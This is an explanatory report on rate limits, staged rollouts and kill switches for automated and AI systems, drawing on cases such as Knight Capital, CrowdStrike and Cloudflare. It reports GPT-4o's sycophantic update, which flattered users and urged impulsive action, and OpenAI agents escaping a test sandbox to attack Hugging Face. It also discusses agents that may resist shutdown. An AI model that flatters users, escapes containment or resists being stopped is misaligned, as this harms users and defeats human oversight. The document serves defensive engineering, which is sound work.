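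*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report written for the Australian government, covers agents from one organisation, agents from several organisations that share a set of rules, and agents on the open internet. For the open internet, the researchers suggest hard limits on how often an agent acts, how often it uses outside tools and how many resources it consumes in total. These limits can apply to one agent or to a group working together. The researchers admit that choosing the thresholds is difficult.

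The group limit matters because agents can start other agents. If the faulty agent starts 40 helpers, each with its own $50 allowance, together they can spend another $2,000.

But a group limit on its own means that one agent's use can stop the others. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that shares a daily allowance for calling an outside service. If the agents use it freely, it runs out early and they all stop, including those that used very little. Telling agents to be careful may not be enough. The report cites GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery. Under neutral instructions, they usually exhausted it quickly, although they could have used it sustainably. An organisation can avoid the problem by giving each agent a smaller limit within the group's total, so that a faulty agent uses up only its own share.

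Reid and colleagues also want to hide the thresholds for shared resources, so that agents cannot exploit them. Hiding them could cause retry storms among honest agents, which would not know how far to slow down. The system can reduce this risk by telling a refused agent how long to wait, but not what the threshold is.

### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Some stock exchanges delay orders on purpose, but far too briefly for anyone to review them. The best-known example is IEX, a US exchange that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, partly by sending them through a long coil of cable.

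This "speed bump" is meant to prevent trades at out-of-date prices. When a share price changes on one exchange, a very fast trader may be able to reach another exchange before its prices update, and buy or sell there at the old price. IEX's software receives prices from other exchanges without the delay, so it can update certain customers' orders before the fast trader's order arrives.

According to *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019), Eurex in Germany introduced delays of 1 or 3 milliseconds for traders who accept a price already on offer. The delay gives whoever posted the price time to withdraw it.

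US rules require exchanges to make their price quotes immediately available, so IEX's delay raised a legal question. The SEC accepted the delay in 2016. IR Impact's *IEX wins full exchange status* (2016) reported that the SEC decided a delay of less than one millisecond still counts as immediate. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves IEX's Registration as National Securities Exchange, Updates Automated Trading Interpretation* explains that the delay must be too short to impair fair and efficient access to the quotes.

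There is some evidence that IEX's delay helped ordinary traders. IEX moved stocks to its new exchange in alphabetical order, so *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) could compare stocks that had moved with those still waiting. Trading costs fell on average. The delay may not explain the whole drop, because becoming an exchange also gave IEX's quotes legal protection against trades at worse prices elsewhere.

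Zhu (2022) also found that IEX's speed bump improved the market, especially for volatile stocks, but that a similar one at NYSE American had little effect. Both exchanges delayed everyone by 350 microseconds, so the length of the delay cannot explain the difference. If every trader waits equally long, the fastest still arrives first. A speed bump is more likely to help if someone can correct an outdated price while the fast order is waiting.

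Economic models also differ on the effects of delays. *Order protection through delayed messaging* (Aldrich et al., 2017) presents a model in which a delay generally makes prices more accurate and trading cheaper. Aoyagi (2021) found that longer delays can increase traders' demand for speed, which would partly defeat the purpose of the delays. A delay on one exchange may also drive fast traders to another and worsen conditions there.

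In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed a larger change called frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price.

Suppose someone is still offering a share for $100 when news makes it worth $101. In a continuous market, the first trader to arrive buys it for $100 and gains a dollar. In a batch auction, several traders can see the news and bid before the interval ends, so competition pushes the price towards $101. If the interval is a tenth of a second, being ten microseconds faster helps only when the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of it, so traders have much less reason to spend money on speed.

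### Delays long enough for review

A person takes about a fifth of a second just to react to a signal and far longer to understand an unusual payment. Most of the delays above therefore help only software or rules written in advance.

| Delay | Length | Who or what can respond |
|---|---|---|
| IEX speed bump | 0.00035 seconds | The exchange's software |
| Batch auction | 0.1 seconds | Traders' software |
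| Virus throttle | At least 1 second for a queued connection | The automatic queue limit |
| Single-stock trading pause | 5 minutes | Traders and their software |
| Hold on refund payments | 1 to 24 hours | The retailer's staff |

The retailer could hold each approved refund for an hour before sending it to the payment company. If the fraud-scoring service then failed for 30 minutes and staff stopped the system, they could cancel all 18,000 approvals before any money left. For a steady fault, a hold of length H reduces the loss from r × T to r × (T − H), or to zero if T is shorter than H, where r is again the rate of damage and T the stopping time. The hold also leaves fewer refunds in flight when the stop arrives, because staff can still cancel those that are waiting.

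A one-hour hold is too short to catch the courier fault, because ten audits an hour take about 14 hours to reveal it. A 24-hour hold would usually prevent the whole loss, but about 605,000 refunds, worth $24 million, would be waiting at any moment. Nearly all of that money would belong to customers with valid claims. The retailer could instead hold only large refunds and those to new customers, but the courier fault would still cause losses on small refunds to existing customers.

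A hold only postpones the loss unless someone examines the payments before they go out. Staff could not check 25,000 refunds individually in an hour, but they could audit a sample and cancel the rest if the sample looked wrong.

Reid and colleagues propose a similar "clearance period" for deals between agents from different companies. In their example, a company buying server hardware authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start of the negotiation, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A clearance period would give the company time to cancel, but only if the seller also waits before shipping the goods or committing its own suppliers. The researchers therefore place the measure in the shared marketplace rather than with the buyer alone.

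Their report also proposes mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its action in the market, because many agents may react to the same signal at once. For example, an energy supplier lowers its price slightly and thousands of shopping agents switch to it. The supplier then raises the price, and the agents all move to the next supplier. A delay would give suppliers, regulators and other agents time to respond.

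A delay can also make this problem worse. Suppose 100,000 agents check prices over an hour, and the supplier raises its price as soon as 10,000 customers have joined. If agents switch immediately, the first 10,000 join and the rest see the higher price. If every switch has to wait a day, the price stays low for the whole hour and all 100,000 decide to switch, ten times as many as without the delay. To prevent this, the marketplace could show the supplier how many orders are waiting and require each agent to check the price again before its order takes effect.

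Some evidence supports making agents decide less often, which is a different measure from the mandatory delay that Reid and colleagues propose. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a crash was about twice as deep when agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes. The agents did not have to wait before acting on their decisions, so the experiment does not test a mandatory delay.

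## Staged rollouts

A staged rollout tries each change to a system on a small group, the canary, before it reaches everyone. This slows only changes to the system, whereas rate limits and imposed delays slow every action it takes. Changes trigger a large share of failures. In Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of the company's outage reports from 2010 to 2017, new program versions triggered 37% of outages and configuration changes, such as new settings, triggered another 31%.

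### A release, step by step

Suppose the retailer has trained a new version of its refund model. A staged release could work as follows:

1. The retailer sends a random 1% of claims, or six a minute, to the new model. The old model decides the rest.
2. The system runs like this for a set observation period, which engineers call bake time.
3. A monitoring program compares the canary with a control group of claims that went to the old model. It might look at the approval rate, the average refund and the number of errors.
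4. If the canary is no worse, the retailer raises the share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%, with a new observation period and comparison each time.
5. If the canary is clearly worse, the release program sends all claims back to the old model and alerts an engineer.

Large companies use more stages. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) lists seven for Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, from a test environment to the last half of its paired regions. More than 20% of Azure's rollouts take over 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours).

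The control group helps to prevent false trips of the automatic cut-offs that a product recall could cause. A recall raises the approval rate in both groups, so the difference between them stays small. Comparing the new model with last week's figures would lose this advantage. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns against such before-and-after comparisons because figures change so much over time, for example between a weekend and a Monday.

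The two groups should also be alike in other ways, such as how long they have been running. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen explain that engineers at CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, start fresh copies of the old version alongside the canary and compare it with those instead of the copies already running. A program that has just started may use memory differently from one that has been running for a while.

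Monitoring has to show the new and old versions separately. In an example from Google, a new version that fails 20% of requests receives 5% of the traffic. The failure rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which is easy to miss.

Engineers want to stop a bad release early, but repeatedly checking an ordinary statistical test raises the chance of a false alarm. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a method used at Netflix that allows continuous checking while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate.

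### How much a canary can reveal

If a fault affects each decision independently with probability p, the chance that it affects at least one of n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A 1% canary handles 8,640 refund decisions a day, so a fault that affects one decision in 10,000 has a 58% chance of occurring in the canary on the first day. The chance that a fault with rate p doesn't occur in n decisions is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% after about 3/p decisions when p is small. The retailer therefore needs to run the canary for about 30,000 decisions, or three and a half days, to be 95% sure that this fault will occur at least once.

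If n decisions pass without a fault, the retailer can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. One day without a fault rules out only fault rates above one in 2,880, and at full volume that rate would still produce 300 faulty decisions a day.

| Share of claims in the canary | Decisions a day | Chance of a 1-in-10,000 fault occurring within a day | Time to reach 95% | Loss per minute if the new version approves everything |
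|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,640 | 58% | 3.5 days | $72 |
| 5% | 43,200 | 98.7% | 17 hours | $360 |
| 10% | 86,400 | 99.98% | 8 hours | $720 |

A small first stage limits the loss from obvious faults, and a larger second stage exposes rare ones faster. Google similarly recommends looking first for clear signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and adding less clear-cut measures as the canary grows.

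The formula gives the chance that a fault occurs, but a person or monitor still has to detect it. If the monitor detects only one faulty decision in ten, it takes about five weeks to reach a 95% chance of detection. The formula also assumes that the canary is representative. If the fault affects only customers in one country and the canary includes none of them, the fault will never appear in the canary.

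How much money a canary saves depends on why detection takes time. Suppose the new model is as bad as the courier fault and approves 74% of claims instead of 70%. Telling these rates apart takes about 1,400 decisions, if the retailer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real fault. The whole system makes that many decisions in just over two minutes, and the canary takes nearly four hours. Either way, the wrong payments come to about $2,200, so the canary has saved no money by the time the retailer can detect the fault.

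The canary reduces the cost of any delay whose length doesn't depend on claim volume. If an engineer takes another 30 minutes to respond, the extra loss is $288 with the canary and $28,800 without it. If only audits reveal the fault, and staff audit ten canary claims an hour, detection still takes about 14 hours, but the loss falls from $820,000 to $8,200.

### Faults that pass a canary

Some faults appear only under heavy load. Suppose a retailer's new refund model looks up three records for each claim, the old one looked up one, and the database can handle 1,000 look-ups a minute. A 1% canary raises the load from 600 look-ups a minute to 612, which is too small a change to notice. The database reaches its limit when a third of claims go to the new model. A release that jumps from 1% to 100% overloads it badly, while one that goes through 10%, 25% and 50% first exceeds the limit at 50%,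 when the retailer can still step back to 25%.

An overloaded database would slow the old model's claims too, so the comparison might show no difference. Google therefore recommends fixed limits, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service, in addition to the comparison.

Other faults come from interactions between systems. CloudKitchens had outages in which a new version changed the format of shared data. Only the new version could read the new format, so the canary had fewer errors than the control group. Dauginis and Chen now also track orders from start to finish. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a related solution, in which a program identifies the services most closely connected to the one being changed and runs their checks as well.

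Machine-learning models also make it harder to compare the new version with the old one. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) points out that the incoming data may be changing during the comparison, and that the same change may have corrupted the new model. If the retailer retrained its model on records from the courier fault, for example, the new version might learn to approve claims for parcels that had arrived.

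Faults can also take time to do harm. Li and colleagues describe a fault that engineers detected more than 32 hours after deployment, with no obvious jump in errors. Microsoft therefore uses two monitors. One covers the hour before and after each deployment, when most catastrophic faults appear, and the other covers 30 days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A longer observation period helps only if the monitor measures the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

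According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it. Its usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because the users in the trial seemed to like it.

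The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback.

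Trying the update on more users would probably not have changed the result. The test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and it thinks they probably made the model more agreeable. The training and the test therefore shared a weakness. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account quoted by Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

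A slower expansion might still have limited the harm. OpenAI recognised the problem after two days of monitoring, by which time everyone had the update. A two-day pause at 10% might have produced the same warning with a tenth as many people affected. But OpenAI's promised remedies focus on better measurement. They include tests for sycophancy, more weight for expert testers' judgement, and an extra trial phase for volunteers. OpenAI also promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when the results from users look good.

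### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a security program that runs on its customers' computers. The company released new versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike did not stage the data files that defined which suspicious behaviour the program looked for.

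CrowdStrike released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes the file reached Windows computers around the world. KL and colleagues put the number that crashed at 8.5 million, and the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule, added in February, that had 21 input fields when the program supplied only 20 values. The tests and the first few data files accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read it. The July file required a particular value there, so the program read beyond the end of its list and crashed Windows. The software that checked the file before release had approved it because it was also written to expect 21 values.

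The February version therefore already contained the fault when it went through a staged rollout. The rollout didn't catch it because a canary can test only the parts of a program that it runs, and no machine ran the faulty part until July.

A canary for the July file would almost certainly have caught the fault. Even if the file had crashed only one computer in ten, a canary group of 29 computers would have had a 95% chance of at least one crash.

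CrowdStrike has since added a canary stage for these files, after which it releases them to successively larger groups, with an observation period after each. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive the files. Within nine days of the crash, it had added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, and another that counts the fields when engineers build the program. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had been switched off. Ten days after the crash, about 1% of Falcon's Windows installations were still offline, which is close to the normal weekly variation.

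### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

The oversized feature file that brought down much of Cloudflare's network was also data, and the company released it without a canary.

| Time on 18 November (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' visitors begin to see errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers bypass part of the system, which reduces the damage |
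| 13:37 | They begin work on restoring an older feature file |
| 14:24 | They stop producing and distributing new files |
| 14:30 | Most core traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

These times come from the detailed timeline in Cloudflare's post, although the post's opening puts the first failures at 11:20. Cloudflare detected the problem in about three minutes but took almost three hours to stop the faulty file.

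Staging contributed to that delay. Cloudflare was introducing new database permissions gradually, so only some of the servers had them, and each new feature file was good or bad depending on which server handled the request. The network repeatedly recovered and failed again, which made the fault look more like an attack. The gradual database change did not limit the damage, because each bad file still went to the whole network. Each system in a chain needs its own staging, or at least a check on what it passes to the next.

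Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company already released its software in stages. New versions went to employees first, then to free customers and then to growing shares of the rest, and the system could automatically reverse a bad release. But configuration changes went everywhere within seconds.

On 5 December, before Cloudflare could fix this, another instant configuration change caused an outage that affected 28% of the applications behind the company's network for about 25 minutes. The engineers had been trying to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* commented that staging every global configuration change could take months of work, and that there had evidently not been enough time since November.

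Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced the end of this work on 1 May 2026. The main new tool, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the results and reverses the change if something goes wrong. If a machine receives a file it can't read, it now keeps using the last good one. If no good file is available, it lets traffic through without the bot detector's scores.

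Cloudflare expects that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the fault. This is plausible because the file caused obvious errors within minutes, but it is the company's own prediction. Cloudflare also says that internal configuration changes are now gradual "in most cases", so some can still reach the whole network at once.

### Staging data and settings

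Engineers at both CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had treated data files as less dangerous than programs, even though a data file can crash an unchanged program. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends gradual rollouts for both data and programs. If new data look wrong, it advises keeping the previous configuration until a person approves the new data.

The retailer should therefore roll out changes to its settings in stages, as well as changes to its refund model. If someone mistypes a fraud threshold as 8 instead of 0.8, the software may approve every claim, as it might with a faulty model.

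Data from other companies are harder to roll out in stages. Cloudflare's bot detector can run on yesterday's features for a while, but the retailer can't use yesterday's delivery records for a parcel sent today. The courier's format change affected both canary and control claims, so comparing them would have shown no difference. The retailer could ask the courier to supply both formats for a week and use the new one for 1% of claims at first. If the courier refused, the retailer could at least hold lost-parcel claims in a queue while someone checked a sample of the new records.

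### Slower fixes and more versions

Staging delays good changes as well as bad ones, but even an urgent repair can have a short canary. Suppose the retailer has repaired the software after the courier fault. Keeping the repair at 1% of claims for a full day would cost almost $1.4 million in further wrong payments, while a five-minute canary would cost about $4,800. The canary would handle 30 claims, enough for a 96% chance of revealing a new fault that affects one decision in ten.

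The retailer could also stop automatic refunds until it had tested the repair, but a security company can't pause attacks on its customers. Most of them remain exposed while it rolls out an urgent fix in stages. Google exempts emergency changes from its gradual rollout requirement. Cloudflare's December outage shows the risk of this exemption, since the change behind it was also urgent.

Staging also requires several versions to run at once and work together. If three connected programs are each partway through a release, there are eight possible combinations of old and new. Support staff need to know which version a customer has, and engineers may have to fix the same fault more than once. CrowdStrike supports three versions of its program for customers who prefer to wait.

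Finding the cause of a fault also becomes harder. About 45% of Azure's clusters, or groups of machines, receive more than one deployment a day, so Li and colleagues needed a separate calculation to identify the change responsible. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, which would limit the retailer to two changes a week at three and a half days per canary.

False trips waste some of this time. KL and colleagues report that Meta reduced the false-positive rate of its release checks from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year, partly by letting engineers test each proposed check on the previous 30 days of data. Too many false trips can also defeat the measure, because people stop believing the warnings. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) mentions cases at Google in which users ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. Google's system also learned from experience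 what was normal, so an engineer who kept retrying a dangerous release could eventually teach it to accept that release.

A staged rollout may not spread risk equally. A randomly chosen canary group spreads it across all customers, but Cloudflare usually starts with its non-paying customers.

### Measured effects on failure rates

Several companies have counted the faults that their canaries caught. These counts may overstate how many failures staging prevents, because engineers might have found some of the faults another way, and others might have done little harm.

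The most detailed figures come from Microsoft, where Li and colleagues built a system to monitor rollouts. Over eight months, it caught 155 critical failures early in rollouts to the machines that run customers' programs. About 92% of its alarms were correct, which implies around 13 false alarms. No bad rollout to these machines caused a major outage during that period.

Their figures for Azure's management software are less convincing. They report that 94.9% of alarms were correct and that the system caught 99.8% of bad rollouts, with two false alarms and two missed faults. Two false alarms at that accuracy imply about 37 correct ones, so with two missed faults the system would have caught only about 95% of bad rollouts. The 99.8% figure fits better if they divided the two misses by all of the roughly 1,200 deployments, most of which had no fault.

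Davidovič and Beyer estimate that automatic canary analysis has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages at Google. Teams that do not use it have noticeably more, although the teams that adopted it may have been more careful to begin with. The developers considered a fairer test, ignoring the warnings for some releases and comparing the results, but decided that too many other things affect the size of an outage for the test to give a clear answer.

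*Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, cites an estimate from Waze, the navigation app, that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. At CloudKitchens, canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, 82% more than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases grew by only 28%. Dauginis and Chen attribute the increase to improvements in their checks. However, more faulty code would also have raised the count, and they do not report whether outages became less frequent.

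## Kill switches

Some faults go undetected in the canary stage, as the one in CrowdStrike's February release did, and someone then has to stop the system itself. A kill switch only starts a series of steps, and the harm can continue if one of them fails.

### The steps of a stop

For the refund system, a complete stop takes five steps:

1. List everything that has to stop. That includes the main refund service, the overnight job that also sends payments, and any claims waiting for a retry.
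2. Take away its access or its power. The retailer could end the programs, cancel the credentials (digital passes) they show to the payment company, or switch off the machines.
3. Reach every copy. If the service runs on 20 machines and the stop reaches 19, the last one still decides 30 claims a minute, or more if the system redirects the other machines' claims to it.
4. Deal with in-flight actions. Staff need a list of the refunds already with the payment company, so that they can cancel some and check the rest.
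5. Confirm the stop from outside. The best evidence is the payment company's own count of incoming refunds, which should fall to zero.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar sequence for AI agents under test. A shutdown controller looks up what the agents have started, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. The first step is the hardest because an agent may have saved instructions in shared memory or changed a setting, and other programs may act on these after the agent has stopped. Stopping an agent can also set off new activity, for example if a scheduler restarts any job that ends unexpectedly.

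The controller therefore depends on good records, which the agents must not be able to alter. If the records are incomplete, it may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping the right tasks. It also cannot stop anything that has left the operator's control.

### Where to cut

An operator can cut off a faulty AI system in several places. The speeds below are rough because they depend on how a company builds its systems.

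| Place to cut | Speed | Precision | What else stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process (the running program) | Seconds | High | Very little | Other copies, helpers and scheduled jobs |
| Credentials | Seconds, or not until they expire | High if each agent has its own | Anything that shares them | Work that needs no credentials |
| Network | Seconds | Medium | Other programs on the same connection, including monitors | Work inside the machine |
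| Model provider | Minutes to a day | Low, unless the provider can cut off one customer | Every product that uses the model | Ordinary programs the agent started |
| Power | Seconds, once someone reaches the switch | Lowest | Everything on the site | Copies elsewhere |

Cancelling credentials can be quick and precise. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that cancelling one credential should also cancel every credential derived from it, so that the cancellation also stops any helpers the agent has created. But the receiving system has to check for cancellations. Suppose the payment company doesn't check and accepts each credential until it expires, an hour after it was issued. A credential cancelled at a random moment still works for another 30 minutes on average. If the refund software is approving everything, and wrong payments total $7,200 a minute, the retailer loses another $216,000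 on average.

An operator also has to decide how much of the agent's identity to remove. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a revoked agent may keep its registration and trusted links to other systems, and so remain a dormant threat. It recommends deleting the identity centrally and notifying every connected organisation of the deletion. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) keeps revocation separate from deletion, because investigators will need the agent's records. It gives each agent one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. The two approaches are compatible if the operator suspends the agent immediately, cancels its access everywhere, and keeps the records after retiring the identity.

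Cutting the power is usually the last resort. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down a data centre as relatively straightforward if the AI system runs only there.

Trying the most precise cut first uses up time if it fails. Suppose the retailer can end one program at no cost, while cutting the network would cost $5,000 in delayed refunds. If it spends two minutes on the first option and the fault continues, it loses $14,400 and still has to cut the network. Trying the precise cut first is worthwhile only if it works at least about three times in four.

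### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which, if run, would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

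In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to begin on 1 August. The new code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed it on SMARS's servers over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. Installing the code in stages could not reveal the mistake, because no orders used the new code until the programme began.

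The first warnings were 97 automatic emails that Knight's system sent to a group of staff between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30. Each named SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were filled but did not pass this information to SMARS.

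Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts at the opening, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, and it did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm when Knight exceeded it. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team looked for the cause while the system went on trading.

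Staff made matters worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The old code contained the fault, so rolling back didn't help, though undoing the latest change is often sensible because changes trigger so many outages. Disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges would have worked whichever version was at fault. If losses had built up steadily, disconnecting it at 9:35 would have limited them to about $51 million. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

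Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC (2013) announced.

### What an exposure limit would have saved

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account in which the position appeared, but it had not linked the limit to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it did not stop them. In one of the firm's trading groups, some strategies already shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

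The SEC's figures allow a rough estimate of what a working limit would have saved. Knight ended with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold short, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. Together these come to $6.65 billion, which grew at an average of $148 million a minute, or $2.5 million a second. Knight lost about 7% of that amount. If the position had grown steadily and the loss had stayed at 7%, the limits would have worked as follows:

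| Automatic limit on the position | Time to reach it | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3.4 minutes | $35 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The position probably grew unevenly, because more servers started adding to it after the failed repair. A firm-wide limit of $2 million would have been useless, since ordinary trading at a broker of that size would have tripped it constantly. But the choice of limit matters less than having one, because even an automatic limit of $500 million would have prevented more than 90% of the loss.

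Actions still in progress when a system reaches a tight limit can push it past that limit. SMARS was producing about 1,500 trades a second, so if a stop had taken one second to work, the position would have grown by another $2.5 million. A firm can prevent this by counting each order as filled as soon as it is sent. Knight's existing limits on some trading groups did not include orders that had been sent but not yet filled.

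The SEC also noted that Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This check needs no estimate of a normal day's trading, because the shares sent for a customer should never exceed the shares the customer ordered. The retailer could likewise compare the refunds it sends with the claims it has approved. That would catch a bug that pays every refund twice, but not the courier fault, where the software approves the wrong claims and then pays each of them once.

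### The dead-man's switch

An ordinary kill switch fails if nobody presses it or the command does not reach the system. A dead-man's switch stops a system unless someone or something regularly renews its permission to run. The name comes from machines such as trains, where the driver has to hold down a handle or pedal and the brakes come on if the driver collapses.

The retailer could build one with short-lived credentials:

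1. The payment company accepts a refund only with a credential that expires after five minutes.
2. A separate monitoring program checks the refund software every minute and, if all is well, issues a new credential.
3. If the monitor finds a fault, breaks down or loses contact, it issues no more credentials, and refunds stop within five minutes.

A credential's lifetime limits the loss after its last renewal. If the software is approving everything, a five-minute credential allows up to $36,000 in further wrong payments, and a one-hour credential up to $432,000.

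A one-minute credential would reduce this to $7,200, but a single missed renewal would then stop the system. If 1% of renewals failed, there would be about 14 false trips a day. With a five-minute credential, the system stops only after five renewals in a row fail, which would almost never happen if failures were independent. But failures often come together, and a ten-minute network outage at the monitor would stop a healthy refund system. A dead-man's switch therefore suits systems with an easy safe state, such as a queue of unpaid refunds.

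The switch is also only as reliable as the check behind each renewal. A monitor that only checked that the refund software was running would keep renewing its credential throughout the courier fault. The switch provides no protection if the refund software can issue its own credentials.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends a similar combination for AI agents, with a permanent record of each agent's identity but only brief, narrow permission to act.

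### Stopping an AI service

Knight could have stopped its losses by disconnecting eight of its own servers. An AI service is harder to stop because many customers may share one model, several companies may each control part of the service, and the system may have passed work to others.

A shared model can be hard to withdraw from only some of its users. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after it had trained a filter to block a known method of getting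 round the models' safeguards.

The following month, during an internal test of hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out to the open internet, and some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The target of an attack can block it but cannot switch off agents running on someone else's machines, and the company that can switch them off must first learn that the agents are its own.

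The retailer could face a milder version of this problem. It might rent its model from one company, run its agents in a second company's data centre and send payments through a third. Each company can stop part of the service, but none can see all of it. If an agent has already asked a warehouse to send replacement goods, switching off the agent doesn't cancel the shipment, so the retailer also has to contact the warehouse.

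If a system can resist being shut down, a kill switch cannot depend on the system's cooperation.

### Emergency controls at AI companies

AI companies have some controls narrower than withdrawing a model. Anthropic's new filter blocked one kind of request and let the others through. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's system prompt was also narrower, and much quicker, than the full rollback.

Other controls apply to individual agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes OpenShell, software from the chipmaker NVIDIA that runs agents in closed-off environments called sandboxes. Restarting a sandbox replaces the agent's credentials and invalidates the old ones. Deleting the sandbox cuts off the program that supervises the agent, so a frozen agent cannot resume.

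Companies have published less about when they would use such controls. Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none provides for halting a model already in operation. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap in the rules on who may pause a model. A company may have better internal instructions than its public framework suggests. If it has none, its engineers, like Knight's, would be able to disconnect the system but have no rule for when to do it.

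### The British guidance of August 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed some of these problems in interim advice on AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it published the advice on 20 August 2026 and plans to replace it with formal guidance. The advice is mainly for organisations whose agents act with considerable autonomy.

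Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, so organisations should also be able to restrict its network access quickly and cut its link to the model. Each measure can cover for another if it fails. For example, a helper program that survives the end of the main process still cannot send anything if its network access is blocked.

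The retailer still has to define "immediately" as a specific deadline, based on the loss it can tolerate, and then show that all the cuts together meet that deadline.

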